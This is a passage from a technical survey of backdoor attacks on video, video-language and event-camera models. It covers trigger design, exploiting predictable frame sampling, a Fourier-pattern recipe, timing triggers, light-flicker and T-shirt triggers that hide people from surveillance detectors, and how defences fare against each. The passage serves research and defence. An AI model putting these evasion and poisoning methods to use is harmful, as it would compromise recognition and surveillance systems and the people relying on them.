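| Trigger | 1 frame | 8 frames | 16 frames | 32 frames |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNet (patch) | 92.6% | 99.6% | 99.7% | 99.6% |
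| SIG (stripes) | 95.3% | 99.6% | 99.95% | 99.97% |
| WaNet (warping) | 69.8% | 94.9% | 98.4% | 99.8% |
| Blend (faint picture) | 65.2% | 96.3% | 98.6% | 99.3% |
| FTrojan (altered wave patterns) | 3.5% | 3.8% | 95.0% | 99.3% |

A patch in one frame of 32 works nearly as well as a patch in all of them, but FTrojan fails completely with one frame or even eight. Hammoud and colleagues attribute the lower success with few frames mostly to the test clips, not to the training. That is plausible for the patch, but with FTrojan the model may never have learned the backdoor from so faint a change. If so, training with the trigger in only one frame would be the worst choice. The dynamic version of FTrojan, which alters different wave patterns in each frame, reached 96.3% success with eight frames. This is one of the few cases in the study where varying the trigger from frame to frame clearly helped.

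The five models trained on one poisoned frame scored between 92.2% and 93.2% on clean UCF-101 videos, with FTrojan's the lowest, compared with 93.95% for a model without a backdoor. Their accuracy may have dropped because they often failed to pick up the trigger and learned from the poisoned videos as if they were mislabelled. On Kinetics-Sounds, however, none of the five one-frame models with static triggers fell below the baseline.

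The experiments count poisoned frames within the sampled clip, so they don't test how often sampling misses the trigger. Poisoning one frame of a 32-frame clip closely approximates a case where the sampler catches only a small part of the trigger, but none of the tests cover a clip that misses it completely. In the 300-frame example, a dense window misses all 30 consecutive trigger frames about 77% of the time, and a model can't respond to a trigger it never receives, however it was trained.

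A backdoor in a video prediction model also weakened when the trigger was missing from some frames. *BadDreamer* (Shuai, Xie and Zeng, 2026) attacks a model that receives four frames from a car's front camera and predicts the next four. The trigger is an oncoming delivery rider in yellow, and the attack succeeds if the rider is missing from all four predicted frames. In the poisoned training sequences, the rider appeared in all four input frames. With 5% of the sequences poisoned, the attack succeeded 92.5% of the time when the rider appeared in all four input frames, and 78.4% in a looser test that allowed the rider to be missing from some of them.

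Shuai and colleagues take the gap as a sign that the backdoor responds most reliably to a trigger that persists over time. But the model without a backdoor also lost the rider less often in the looser test, 11.3% of the time instead of 18.8%, so about half the gap may be unrelated to the backdoor.

### From 32 frames to 16

Li and colleagues tested their attack when the attacker does not know the sampling rule. They added their trigger, a faint pattern spread over every frame, to 32-frame videos and then reduced the videos to 16 frames. On UCF-101, with a 3D network called S3D, the attack succeeded 96.36% of the time and clean accuracy was 90.98%. Without the reduction, the figures were 96.9% and 90.3%, so halving the number of frames made almost no difference.

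This is a mild test, although they describe it as a realistic attack scenario. The trigger was in every frame, so the sampler could not miss it and could only change its rhythm. The frame reduction apparently applied to both the training and test videos, which would let the model learn whatever pattern was left. The videos had also already been cut to 32 frames before this reduction. A harder test would put the trigger in full-length videos and use different sampling steps in training and testing. The result does show that an attacker doesn't need to know the exact sampling rule if the trigger fills the whole clip.

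### Sampling in video language models

Video language models receive longer videos than action-recognition models do, and they sample frames in different ways. Some take a fixed number of evenly spaced frames, so the gaps grow with the length of the video. Others take a fixed number of frames per second up to a limit. *Meta-Video* (2026), a framework for testing these models, switches to even spacing over the whole video once the limit is reached.

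*Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) gives two frames per second for most tests of that model, with at most 2,048 frames. *VideoNet* (2026), an action-recognition benchmark, lists settings for several other models, based mostly on their developers' recommendations. The last column below shows roughly how far apart the frames would be in a ten-minute video if a system that reached its limit spread the frames evenly:

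| Model | Sampling rule | Gap in a ten-minute video |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL | 2 per second, at most 2,048 | 0.5 seconds |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1 per second | 1 second |
| GPT-5.4 | 1 per second, at most 256 | 2.3 seconds |
| Molmo2 | 4 per second, at most 64 | 9.4 seconds |
| GPT-5 | 1 per second, at most 56 | 10.7 seconds |
| InternVL3.5 | Evenly spaced, at most 48 | 12.5 seconds |

If an attacker places a five-second trigger without regard to the sampler, Qwen3-VL would receive about ten frames of it, but InternVL3.5 would receive none about 60% of the time. These figures depend on the sampling settings used in particular tests, which whoever runs the model can change. *MEDit-Bench* (2026), a video-editing benchmark, uses 32 frames for InternVL3.5 and leaves Gemini's sampling to Google's software, so an outsider can't be sure what Gemini receives.

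*MEDit-Bench* also combines every four frames into one picture, a two-by-two grid, when it gives GPT-5 a video longer than 80 seconds. A small patch then takes up a quarter of its former share of the picture, and a change over time becomes a difference between neighbouring tiles. A backdoor trained on separate frames might not respond to a trigger altered in this way.

Evenly spaced sampling without a random start is also predictable. According to *PhysBrain 1.5* (2026), a report on models for robotics, the standard software for Qwen3-VL spaces frames evenly over the video and rounds their positions to the nearest whole frame. For a 150-frame video sampled at one frame per second, *It Takes Little to Rewrite Perception* (2026) lists the selected frames as 0, 50, 99 and 149. An attacker who knows this could alter just those four frames, under 3% of the video, and every frame the model receives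 would be altered.

By the same rule, all four would still reach the model at two frames per second, but they would be among ten sampled frames. At four frames per second, only the first and last would reach the model, among twenty. Trimming a second from the video would also move most of the sampled positions.

Newer systems are less predictable because they choose frames according to the content or the question. *Penguin-VL* (2026) offers an option that starts from the key frames in the compressed file, which the person who encodes the video can influence. The model in *VideoBrain* (2026) starts with 16 evenly spaced frames and can request more if needed. *video-SALMONN-R³* (2026) describes a model that processes the whole video at low resolution, then one segment in more detail. In such systems, whether a trigger reaches the model can depend on what the user asks. Some attacks target the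 frame selection itself, such as those in *Poisoning Prompt-Guided Sampling in Video Large Language Models* (2025), but they are not backdoors because they alter the video at test time and plant nothing during training.

### Visible to people and missed by the model

In *Failures to Surface Harmful Contents in Video Large Language Models*, Cao, Song and colleagues (2025) replaced four seconds of ordinary videos with violent, criminal or pornographic footage that any viewer would notice, then asked five open models whether the video contained that kind of material. The models wrongly answered no in 93% to 100% of cases, averaged over the three kinds of footage. This was also a test-time change to the input of models without backdoors, but a trigger faces the same sampling problem.

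Sparse sampling explains only part of the result. Sixteen evenly spaced frames from a two-minute video are about eight seconds apart, so a four-second insert should fall between them only about half the time. Cao and colleagues list one of the five models, LLaVA-Video, as sampling one frame per second, which would capture about four frames of the insert. LLaVA-Video still missed 95% of the inserts. When the researchers laid the footage over every frame at half strength, the five models missed it 76% to 100% of the time.

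The models evidently failed to use much of what they received. When Cao and colleagues tested LLaVA-Video's image encoder (the part that turns frames into features) on its own, it recognised the harmful videos better than the full model did. *Moment-Video* (2026) reports a similar problem with brief events in newer models. Reviewers judged that frames sampled at eight per second held enough evidence to answer at least 278 of 300 questions, but the open models answered only 21% to 32% of those correctly. Denser sampling helps somewhat. On *FastBench* (2026), which tests fast-moving scenes, the smaller Qwen3-VL model's score rose from 32.9% at two frames per second to 44.6% at 24.

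A backdoored model probably wouldn't miss a brief trigger the way these models generally miss brief events, because poisoned training ties the trigger to the output. In action recognition, a patch in one frame of 32 was enough to activate the backdoor more than 92% of the time. The gaps between sampled frames are still an obstacle, because a trigger that falls in one never reaches the model.

Small triggers are also at risk because language models often shrink frames to save computation. The model in *video-SALMONN-R³* limits each frame to 44,100 pixels on its first pass. At that limit, a 20 by 20 pixel square in a 1,280 by 720 frame would shrink to about 4 by 4 pixels, the same size as the piece of the corner patch left by the central crop in the earlier example.

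### Whether random sampling is a defence

A victim could pick frames at random or start sampling from a random point. This is easy to do and would stop an attacker from altering only the four frames the model will receive. The attacker can respond by altering a longer stretch, which makes the trigger easier for a person to notice, or by trying again. If a dense random window includes the trigger 23% of the time, at least one of five submissions will succeed about 72% of the time, and at least one of ten about 92%. Retrying may be enough for an attacker who only needs to get one video past a filter, so limiting repeated submissions would make random sampling more useful.

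A victim who samples clips at random could detect some triggers by comparing the model's predictions across clips instead of only averaging them. When a trigger occupies one short stretch, the model will assign some clips to the target class with high confidence and others to the true action. Averaging hides this disagreement, but the victim could use it to flag the video for review. Some clean videos would also be flagged, since a recording may show two different actions in sequence. The check would miss a trigger that fills the whole video, because the model would then give every clip the same wrong label. Neither Hammoud and colleagues nor Li and colleagues tested such a check.

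## Triggers spread across the whole clip, and what defences can see (2023 to 2026)

A trigger that fills the whole video can be too faint to notice in any one frame. Li and colleagues designed such a trigger in 2023 and presented it at AAAI in 2024. They argue that earlier attacks only repeated an image trigger in each frame, which made them vulnerable to defences designed for images, and that a pattern spread over time escapes those defences. The attack works well, but spreading the trigger over time may not be what defeats the defences, because the trigger is also much fainter than most of those they compared it with.

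### A clip as a sum of waves

The attacker mislabels the poisoned videos as the target class but does not know the architecture of the victim's network. They therefore can't fit the trigger to a copy of that network, as Zhao and colleagues did, and create the trigger with a mathematical procedure instead.

Any clip equals a weighted sum of fixed "basis videos". In the main experiments the basis comes from the discrete Fourier transform, so each basis video is a wave pattern with a certain fineness across the picture and a certain speed over time. If *v* is the clip, bₙ a basis video and rₙ its weight, or coefficient, then

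v = Σ rₙ bₙ

The attacker picks a set *I* of coefficients, adds the same amount δ to each, and turns the result back into a clip. Some pixel values may now be fractions or fall outside the valid range of 0 to 255, so a last operation, Π, brings them back to valid values:

ṽ = Π(v + δ Σ bₙ), with the sum over the chosen set *I*

A single pixel over four frames shows how this works. Suppose its brightness is 100, 104, 108, 104. This equals an average of 104 plus a slow wave, with no fast flicker at all. The attacker raises the flicker's coefficient from 0 to 2:

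| | Frame 1 | Frame 2 | Frame 3 | Frame 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 104 | 104 | 104 | 104 |
| Slow wave | −4 | 0 | +4 | 0 |
| Added flicker | +2 | −2 | +2 | −2 |
| New brightness | 102 | 102 | 110 | 102 |

None of the new values looks odd by itself. The trigger is the alternation between frames, and averaging the four frames cancels it out. If the original value in frame 1 had been 254, the sum would be 256, and Π would cut it to 255.

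The real attack alters 6,250 coefficients, whose waves vary across the width and height of the picture as well as over time. Li and colleagues report an average PSNR of 42.9 decibels, which corresponds to a typical change of about 1.8 brightness levels out of 255. They measured visibility in small windows so that untouched areas could not hide a conspicuous patch, but they did not measure flicker between frames or ask human viewers.

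The term that the attacker adds does not depend on the clip, so every poisoned video receives the same faint moving pattern, apart from the final correction of pixel values. The trigger closely resembles the soft stripes in SIG, but its stripes change over time.

### A frequency range that does not fit 32 frames

It is unclear how fast the pattern changes, because the attack supposedly alters time frequencies 35 to 44, but a clip of 32 frames only has frequencies 0 to 31. The appendix and the version that Li and colleagues published at AAAI give the same range, and one experiment in the appendix goes up to frequency 99.

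None of the obvious explanations fits all the details. Fourier frequencies repeat, so number 35 on a 32-frame axis would be the same wave as number 3. But numbers 90 to 99 would then be among the slowest waves, whereas the researchers treat them as fast and found that they mostly worked less well. Padding the clips to a longer time axis would make room for the numbers, but doubling the axis would halve the trigger's strength. The published settings already imply a typical change of 1.7 levels on 32 frames, which is close to the reported figure. Nor could the researchers have swapped the time axis with one of the picture's axes, because some of their experiments chose 50 or 85 positions along an axis that would then have had only 32.

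The recipe may also concentrate the trigger in a few frames instead of spreading it across the clip. In the four-frame example, adding 2 to both the slow wave and the flicker changes the frames by +4, −2, 0 and −2, because the two waves reinforce each other in frame 1 and partly cancel afterwards. Similarly, adding an equal amount to each of ten neighbouring frequencies on a 32-frame axis would put about 90% of the pattern's energy (the sum of the squared changes) into the first three and last two frames.

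If the researchers followed their published recipe, their trigger is closer to a faint pulse at the two ends of the clip than to an even pattern. They write that only a combination of subtle patterns in consecutive frames can activate the backdoor, but they did not test clips with the pattern in only some frames.

### Results on four networks and a transformer

Besides UCF-101 and HMDB-51, Li and colleagues used the Greek Sign Language dataset, reduced to 50 randomly chosen signs to save computation. Each cell gives clean accuracy without and with the backdoor, and then the attack success rate, with 20% of each class poisoned:

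| Network | UCF-101 | HMDB-51 | Greek Sign Language |
|---|---|---|---|
| SlowFast | 84.5% → 81.0%; 97.9% | 60.6% → 59.8%; 97.6% | 95.3% → 89.6%; 99.9% |
| Res(2+1)D | 77.4% → 69.9%; 99.4% | 53.6% → 53.0%; 99.6% | 95.6% → 91.1%; 100% |
| S3D | 90.6% → 90.3%; 96.9% | 69.3% → 67.5%; 90.4% | 95.4% → 93.8%; 100% |
| I3D | 89.0% → 87.5%; 97.3% | 66.6% → 59.0%; 85.0% | 94.2% → 92.2%; 99.5% |

The attack succeeded more than 95% of the time in ten of the twelve combinations. Clean accuracy fell by about three points on average, but by more than five in three cases, including 7.6 points for I3D on HMDB-51. That combination also had the lowest success rate, so the pattern may have been hard for I3D to learn from such a small dataset. For the same combination, a cosine basis raised the success rate to 96.8%, and a wavelet basis, whose patterns each cover only a small block of pixels and frames, raised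 it to 99.4%. Accuracy fell by less than two points with either basis.

Res(2+1)D learned the backdoor most readily, and it learned the trigger before the actions, which may be why its accuracy on UCF-101 dropped by 7.5 points. S3D learned the backdoor least readily. With 5% of the training set poisoned, altering 625 coefficients at each time frequency gave success rates of around 80% on SlowFast and Res(2+1)D, but a similar rate on S3D required altering 7,225.

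The attack also worked on TimeSformer, a transformer that relates patches from different frames directly instead of sliding filters over them. On 8-frame clips from UCF-101, it succeeded 97.8% of the time with the Fourier basis and 99.9% with the cosine basis. Accuracy on clean clips was 93.2% and 92.2% respectively, but there is no figure for a TimeSformer without the backdoor to compare these with.

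In the sign-language tests, the attacker turned every sign into the same target sign. Li and colleagues acknowledge that a real attacker would more likely want to change a few specific words, such as "help" into "fine". They did not test this because so few words might not supply enough poisoned samples. Success rates for turning every sign into one are weak evidence of how well the narrower attack would work.

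### Collateral damage

Li and colleagues observed "collateral damage", in which frequencies lower than those used in training also activated the backdoor. The effect was weaker at higher frequencies. The attack's success rate on SlowFast dropped quickly above frequency number 50, while its success rate on Res(2+1)D remained high. With the cosine basis, the unintended activation was strongest in the middle of the range. The researchers suspect that the final correction of pixel values is the cause, because it slightly disturbs all the other coefficients. The network could then learn those disturbances along with the intended pattern.

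The waves' alignment suggests another cause. All the waves peak in the first frame whatever their frequency, so the pattern in that frame is the same for any ten neighbouring frequencies. A network that had learned to recognise this pattern would respond at least somewhat to any such set. Giving each wave a random starting point would test this, because the waves would no longer peak together.

Collateral damage could help a defender, who could set off the backdoor without guessing the exact frequencies. The researchers leave open how collateral damage affects defences.

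### How large the search is

Reconstructing a trigger, as Neural Cleanse does, is much harder with video, as Hammoud and colleagues point out. A colour frame of 224 by 224 pixels has

224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 values

and a clip of 32 such frames has

32 × 150,528 = 4,816,896.

The larger number applies to a free-form search, in which every pixel of every frame can change independently. In the 2020 test, this search may have got stuck or found accidental patterns for clean classes.

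A defender who assumes a static trigger can search for a single-frame pattern and copy it to every frame, which brings the search back to 150,528 values. This would work for BadNet's white square or a fixed faint picture. It needs more computation than the image case, because every step still runs the video network on whole clips and the defender has to repeat the search for each class. It also can't find the four-frame flicker, since the best static match for +2, −2, +2, −2 is no change.

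A defender cannot find some triggers by searching for a fixed pattern, whatever its size. A stutter, for example, repeats the video's own frames, so its pixel values differ in every clip. The defender would have to search over editing operations instead, such as "repeat frame *k*", and a 32-frame clip allows only a few dozen of these.

Li and colleagues make the stronger claim that, for their own trigger, even a defender who knew about the Fourier transform would face a frequency range that "extends infinitely". But a clip has exactly as many Fourier coefficients as pixel values, so this search is no larger than the free-form search over pixels. A defender who guessed that the attacker had shifted a block of neighbouring frequencies by equal amounts would have far fewer possibilities to try.

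### Two sets of defence tests

Hammoud and colleagues thought reconstruction needed too much computation and tested three other methods. Activation clustering caught 34% of the samples with BadNet, SIG or FTrojan triggers, and none of those with frame lag or motion blur. It also wrongly flagged 13% to 15% of clean samples. At the BadNet rates, it would remove about 320 poisoned videos and 1,200 clean ones from their UCF-101 training set, which contained about 950 poisoned videos. About 8% of the remaining videos would be poisoned, probably more than enough for the backdoor to work.

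STRIP, which blends each input with others, separated BadNet and FTrojan samples from clean ones, but not samples with natural triggers. It probably missed frame lag because the second video keeps moving during the stutter, so the repeated frames are no longer identical after blending. Pruning inactive neurons reduced clean accuracy to chance, but the attacks still succeeded.

Li and colleagues tested eight defences on SlowFast and UCF-101. Three of them (Neural Cleanse, its refinement TABOR, and PT-RED) reconstruct a trigger for each class and flag a class if its anomaly score exceeds 2. PT-RED looks for a small pattern added to the whole input. STRIP's figures are the share of triggered inputs it detects when it also flags 15% of clean inputs.

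| Trigger | Neural Cleanse | PT-RED | TABOR | STRIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fourier pattern | 0.1 | 1.6 | 0.2 | 25.7% |
| BadNet | 134.1 | 13.5 | 7.2 | 93.5% |
| Blend | 173.1 | 9.6 | 18.7 | 96.8% |
| SIG | 269.2 | 2.3 | 15.5 | 98.8% |
| WaNet | 166.7 | 23.5 | 120.6 | 24.5% |
| FTrojan | 3.4 | 2.7 | 1.9 | 24.9% |

The Fourier pattern is the only trigger that escapes all three reconstruction methods, though FTrojan narrowly escapes TABOR. To save time, the researchers computed the scores from only the first ten of the 101 classes, which they knew included the target. They do not say whether the reconstructed trigger could differ from frame to frame. If it had to be the same in every frame, these methods could not represent the Fourier pattern, and the result would be little evidence that the pattern escapes a defender who allows for change over time.

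The STRIP results are the clearest reason to doubt that spreading the trigger over time is what lets it evade defences. STRIP did about equally badly on the Fourier pattern, WaNet and FTrojan, and the last two are image triggers repeated in every frame. All three are hard to see, and a faint change tends to disappear when STRIP blends the clip with another. The researchers could have tested whether faintness or variation over time explains the result by repeating one frame of the Fourier pattern throughout the clip at the same strength and running the defences again.

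### How far the two studies conflict

On a first reading the studies disagree. Hammoud and colleagues conclude that image defences do not work well on video, while Li and colleagues write that these defences catch frame-by-frame triggers. But the second claim rests mostly on trigger reconstruction, which the first study never ran. The methods that both studies used gave these results for image triggers:

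| Defence | Hammoud and colleagues | Li and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Activation clustering, share of poisoned samples caught | BadNet 34%, SIG 34%, FTrojan 34% | BadNet 0%, SIG 35%, FTrojan 0% |
| STRIP | Flags BadNet and FTrojan | Flags BadNet, mostly misses FTrojan |
| Pruning, attack success rate | Stays very high | BadNet 99% → 62%, SIG 100% → 97%, FTrojan 83% → 8% |

The two studies' results agree for STRIP against BadNet and for activation clustering against SIG. Much of the disagreement is over FTrojan, but the attack was weaker in the first study, where it succeeded 83.4% of the time before any defence, compared with over 99% in the second. The networks and training also differed. Without a backdoor, the SlowFast model in the second study reached 84.5% accuracy, compared with 96.7% in the first.

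The pruning tests also used different data and procedures. Hammoud and colleagues removed more and more neurons from a Kinetics-Sounds model. Li and colleagues removed a tenth of the neurons in one layer, which lowered the Fourier pattern's success rate from 97.9% to 86.8%.

Activation clustering may have failed in the second study because poisoned videos far outnumbered real ones in the target class, a problem that is not specific to video. The method treats the smaller of two groups in a class as poisoned, so the group it flagged was more likely to consist of real videos. Hammoud and colleagues avoided this by comparing suspicious samples with a clean set, although the outsourced trainer in their threat model does not have to hand over any poisoned samples to check.

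In the second study, image defences did not reliably *remove* frame-by-frame triggers either. Neural attention distillation, which retrains a model to imitate a cleaned-up copy of itself, lowered the success rates of WaNet and FTrojan to about 2% and 1% and that of the Fourier pattern to 86.1%, but left BadNet, Blend and SIG above 98%. The claim that image defences catch such triggers therefore holds for reconstruction, and for STRIP when the trigger is conspicuous.

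Both studies took their defences from image classification, and neither describes adapting them to the time axis. Their experiments therefore don't show how well a defence designed to account for change over time would work.

### Triggers made only of timing

Work on event cameras takes temporal triggers to their limit. Each pixel in these cameras reports an "event" when its brightness rises or falls, giving the position, time and direction of the change. The output is a stream of these events, with no frames. Researchers usually process this data with spiking neural networks, whose neurons add up incoming signals, gradually lose the stored total, and fire when it passes a threshold. The timing of the inputs therefore affects the network's output even if their number stays the same.

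In *Temporal Poisoning*, Riaño, Picek and colleagues (2026) changed only the times of events. If a pixel reports 3, 1, 0 and 2 events in four successive intervals, the attacker can move all six into the second interval. Every pixel's total stays the same, so a picture that adds up the whole recording is identical before and after. The individual intervals change drastically, whereas the Fourier pattern changes each frame only slightly.

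The attacker replaces some recordings of the target class with retimed versions, so the labels stay correct. To do this, the attacker has to know how the victim divides recordings into intervals. The researchers first trained each model on clean data and then continued with poisoned data. They tested three kinds of retiming. A burst squeezes all events into one of 16 intervals, "front-loading" moves them toward the start, and a shift delays all events and moves any that run past the end back to the beginning.

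N-MNIST and CIFAR10-DVS are event versions of two image datasets, and DVS-Gesture contains hand gestures. The attacker poisoned 10% of the target class in the first two and 50% in the third, which is between 1% and 4% of each whole training set.

| Dataset and network | Burst | Front-loading | Shift | Clean accuracy without → with backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| N-MNIST, convolutional | 100% | 69% | 22% | 99% → 99% |
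| N-MNIST, transformer | 100% | 99% | 0% | 99% → 97–98% |
| DVS-Gesture, convolutional | 84% | 73% | 2% | 78% → 77% |
| DVS-Gesture, transformer | 100% | 53% | 3% | 93% → 67–70% |
| CIFAR10-DVS, convolutional | 78% | 100% | 5% | 62% → 54–55% |
| CIFAR10-DVS, transformer | 63% | 100% | 4% | 60% → 46–49% |

On N-MNIST the burst needed only 59 poisoned recordings, less than 0.1% of the training set. A clean N-MNIST model assigned retimed recordings to the target class at most 1.2% of the time, so the effect comes from the poisoning. The CIFAR10-DVS burst results vary widely between the three training runs, and half of the models lose so much clean accuracy that an acceptance test would probably reject them.

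The gesture transformer lost between 23 and 26 points with each of the three triggers, including the shift, which it never learned. Something other than the backdoor must therefore have caused the loss, perhaps the second phase of training. Gesture recognition is also the closest of the three tasks to action recognition, because the timing of events carries information about the class. Timing matters little for a picture of a digit or an aeroplane, so a network can use it for the trigger. This might explain part of the difference, although the gesture dataset also has only 97 recordings in the target class.

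Miah, Vu and Bi (2026), in *T-Backdoor*, changed the labels as well and report success rates near 100% on three event datasets, with only minor losses of clean accuracy. Their triggers change the playback speed, delay the recording or swap pairs of frames, where a frame holds the events of one interval. The delay resembles the shift that failed with correct labels. The networks and the exact operations differ, so the labels may not fully explain the difference in results, but image triggers on ordinary video showed the same contrast.

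Miah and colleagues say that all three triggers preserve the distribution of events, but only swapping preserves it exactly. If a ten-frame recording plays at double speed, their formula keeps frames 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9 and fills the other five places with copies of frame 10. A delay repeats the first frame and drops the last ones, and a simple count of events could expose either change.

### Defences that use the time axis

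To test image defences on event data, Riaño and colleagues had to decide when each one should sum or average the time intervals. A version of STRIP that first summed each recording over time caught 1% of triggered inputs at a false-alarm rate of 1%, the same as guessing, because the summed inputs were identical to clean ones. Keeping the intervals separate hardly helped, because the events of the second recording, which STRIP overlays on the input, hid the burst.

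Although spectral signatures averaged internal features over time, it detected every recording poisoned with the burst on the convolutional networks for N-MNIST and DVS-Gesture. It was unreliable on the other four models. Standard Neural Cleanse, which looks for a pattern that is constant in time, missed the backdoor in all three convolutional networks. It correctly flagged the target class in two of three runs on the N-MNIST transformer, apparently because a small spatial change was enough to make the model predict that class.

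The researchers then used Neural Cleanse to search for one multiplier per interval, 16 numbers in total, and it recovered a burst-like profile on every model. They present this as a diagnosis, not a detector, because they did not compare profiles across classes. The result still shows that adding the time dimension to a search can make the search smaller, if the defender guesses the right kind of trigger.

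Their own detector examines the recording instead of the model. It computes the share of the recording's events in each time interval, then checks whether this profile is unusually concentrated, differs from the average clean profile, or is shifted in time. The researchers set the thresholds using 2,000 clean recordings. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, the detector caught 100% of recordings with the burst or front-loading and 93% to 94% of those with the shift. The researchers chose these features knowing what the triggers would change, and they warn that an attacker who preserved the same statistics might evade the detector.

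*Unsupervised Backdoor Detection and Mitigation for Spiking Neural Networks* (Li, 2025, a different Li from the one behind the Fourier attack) proposes a method that examines the model instead. It identifies the target class without any data by tracking the stored totals in the last layer of spiking neurons over time. A second step limits the weights between early layers to weaken the backdoor. Miah and colleagues tested their timing triggers against seven defences, including the detection method, and report that the triggers withstood them.

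Backdoor defences designed for ordinary video seem to be much rarer. The nearest thing in the action-recognition experiments is AdvIT, the optical-flow check that worked on the 2020 square but hardly on smooth noise. A counterpart to the event-timing detector could measure how much each frame differs from the one before. Repeated frames would appear as sudden zeros. The Fourier pattern would be harder to find this way, because ordinary movement produces differences that easily hide a change of two brightness levels.

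The trigger's weak point is probably that it is the same in every poisoned video. A victim who holds the training data could average many clips of one class, which would largely cancel out their varied content and leave any shared pattern. With 1,900 poisoned clips in the target class, a pattern of two brightness levels might well become visible, especially if the victim averages the Fourier coefficients rather than the pixels. Li and colleagues did not test this. An attacker could counter it by varying the pattern from clip to clip, but that might make the backdoor harder to learn.

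## Triggers placed in front of the camera (2022 to 2026)

The Fourier pattern and retimed events both require an attacker to edit a recording before the model receives it. Someone standing in front of a security camera can't do that. The owner's system controls when a clip starts and which frames the model receives, so this attacker can only change the scene. They can bring in an object, alter the light or make a particular movement, such as the nod in the 2024 study of skeleton-based action recognition.

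In return, the attacker can use the backdoor without access to the system. An object also avoids most of the sampling problem, because a trigger worn for a whole visit appears in every frame where the camera can see it.

The attacker still has to plant the backdoor during training. If the victim trains on footage from its own cameras, the attacker might do this in front of those cameras, by repeatedly performing the target action with the trigger in view. The labels would be correct, so the attacker would probably have to supply a large share of the target class's training clips, as in other clean-label attacks.

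### What happens between the scene and the network

A trigger looks much smaller as it moves away from the camera. Suppose a phone films a logo 20 centimetres wide, and the video is 1,920 pixels wide with a horizontal field of view of about 65 degrees. The logo is about 300 pixels wide at one metre and 38 at eight metres. If the software then shrinks the picture to a width of 416 pixels, a common input size for object detectors, the logo is 65 pixels wide at one metre and only eight at eight metres. Turning the logo 60 degrees away from the camera halves its apparent width, and an arm or a passer-by may cover part of it.

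Dim light adds noise, and many cameras adjust brightness and colour automatically. Compression discards fine detail, so a pattern as faint as the Fourier trigger would probably be lost, while a large coloured object would survive. An unknown start time matters only for triggers that change over time.

Research on still images gave some reason to expect that ordinary objects could serve as triggers under these conditions. *Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Learning Systems in the Physical World* (2020) used physical objects as triggers against three face-recognition networks and reports that the attack still worked when the pictures contained artefacts.

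### Room light as a trigger

Light falls on the whole scene, so cropping can't remove it. *Over the Air Adversarial Flickering Attacks Against Video Recognition Networks* (2021) used this in an adversarial attack on I3D, not a backdoor. The attack shifted all the pixels of a frame by the same amount and varied the shift between frames, similar to how natural videos often change when the lighting changes.

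*Palette* (Gong, Fang and colleagues, 2024) uses a similar change as a backdoor trigger for action recognition. Wen and colleagues call it the first physically realisable backdoor framework for video. They describe the trigger as shifts in the red, green and blue values that resemble natural light, so the attacker doesn't have to modify the video file. A coloured lamp could presumably produce such shifts. The survey lists I3D as the network and classes the attack as black-box, which normally means the attacker doesn't know the internals of the victim's model.

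The attacker can't know when the victim's clip will start. Suppose the light shifts a colour by 6, 3, 0 and −3 in four successive frames and then repeats. If the clip starts two frames late, the model receives 0, −3, 6 and 3. Wen and colleagues write that "rolling operations" make the backdoor more robust to such mismatches. They probably mean that the attacker moves frames of the trigger from one end of the sequence to the other during training, so that the model learns to respond to the trigger from any starting point.

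Rolling would not help if the trigger's period, measured in frames, changed. A light that repeats every 0.32 seconds has a period of eight frames at 25 frames per second, but 9.6 frames at 30 frames per second. If the sampler then skips frames, the period changes further.

A lamp also can't shift every pixel by the same amount, because a white shirt reflects most of the extra light and a black jacket reflects very little. Multiplying the pixel values, as the luminance trigger does, comes closer to a lamp's effect. Wen and colleagues report that Palette outperformed existing video backdoor attacks but give no success rates, so their survey alone doesn't show how much these differences matter.

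### Filming a flickering screen

In a rebroadcast attack on face authentication, the light comes from the screen of the impostor's phone. The luminance study simulated rotations, zooms and colour corrections, which are only some of the changes the signal undergoes in such an attack. The screen's timing must also match the camera's.

Recording a video with a camera can remove the blue flicker used by Guo and colleagues. At its fastest, the flicker makes a constant blue value of 200 alternate between 200 and 172 from frame to frame. Suppose the camera records at the same frame rate as the video and exposes each frame for the full interval, but starts halfway through each displayed frame. Every recorded frame then mixes two neighbouring frames equally and has a blue value of 186, so the flicker disappears. A short exposure would preserve most of it.

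A slower flicker with a period of eight frames would survive the long exposure. Its blue values range from 172 to 200 on the screen and would still range from 174 to 198 in the recording. But a camera with automatic exposure may partly cancel a very slow change in brightness. When filming, a medium speed may therefore be safer for the attacker than the fast rhythms that worked best in digital tests.

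An attacker can also use light that flickers too fast for people to notice. *Light Can Hack Your Face! Black-box Backdoor Attack on Face Recognition Systems* (2020) proposes lighting the room with smart LED bulbs that flash in a rapid on-off pattern, offset between colours. The trigger consists of the edges and colours this creates in the captured picture. These probably appear because many cameras record a frame row by row, so the light is on for some rows and off for others, leaving bands across the picture. A reviewer who watched the recording might still see the bands.

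### A T-shirt that hides its wearer

The most detailed physical tests in this section come from object detection, in which a network draws a box around each person or object in a picture. Surveillance systems run detectors on camera footage, but the detectors in these tests process each frame separately. The results show whether a physical trigger still works when filmed, but not whether it works on models that combine frames.

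In *Dangerous Cloak*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2022) planted a backdoor that stops a detector from drawing a box around anyone wearing a blue T-shirt with a cartoon bear. They bought the shirt online for about $3.50. They mainly assume that the attacker is a third party hired to train the detector.

To make the poisoned data, the researchers filmed three volunteers indoors and outdoors in the blue shirt and in black and yellow versions of it. They drew a box around every person except the one in blue. These 502 frames made up about 3% of the training set. The researchers later added 50 pictures taken in poorer light or from farther away, so the attacker had prepared for some of the test conditions.

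For the main tests, they filmed 17 videos on a phone at 60 frames per second, with people who did not appear in the training data. The attack succeeds on a frame if no box overlaps the wearer sufficiently. Three one-stage detectors, which predict all boxes in a single pass, gave these average success rates:

| Scene | Greatest distance | YOLO-V3 | YOLO-V4 | CenterNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indoors | 2 m | 90.5% | 94.7% | 100% |
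| Corridor, partly backlit | 5 m | 98.1% | 100% | 91.4% |
| Camera moving around the wearer | 1 m | 100% | 99.8% | 100% |
| Outdoors | 7 m | 99.3% | 99.4% | 98.4% |
| Car park entrance, low light | 8 m | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Crowded basketball court | 10 m | 100% | 99.1% | 100% |

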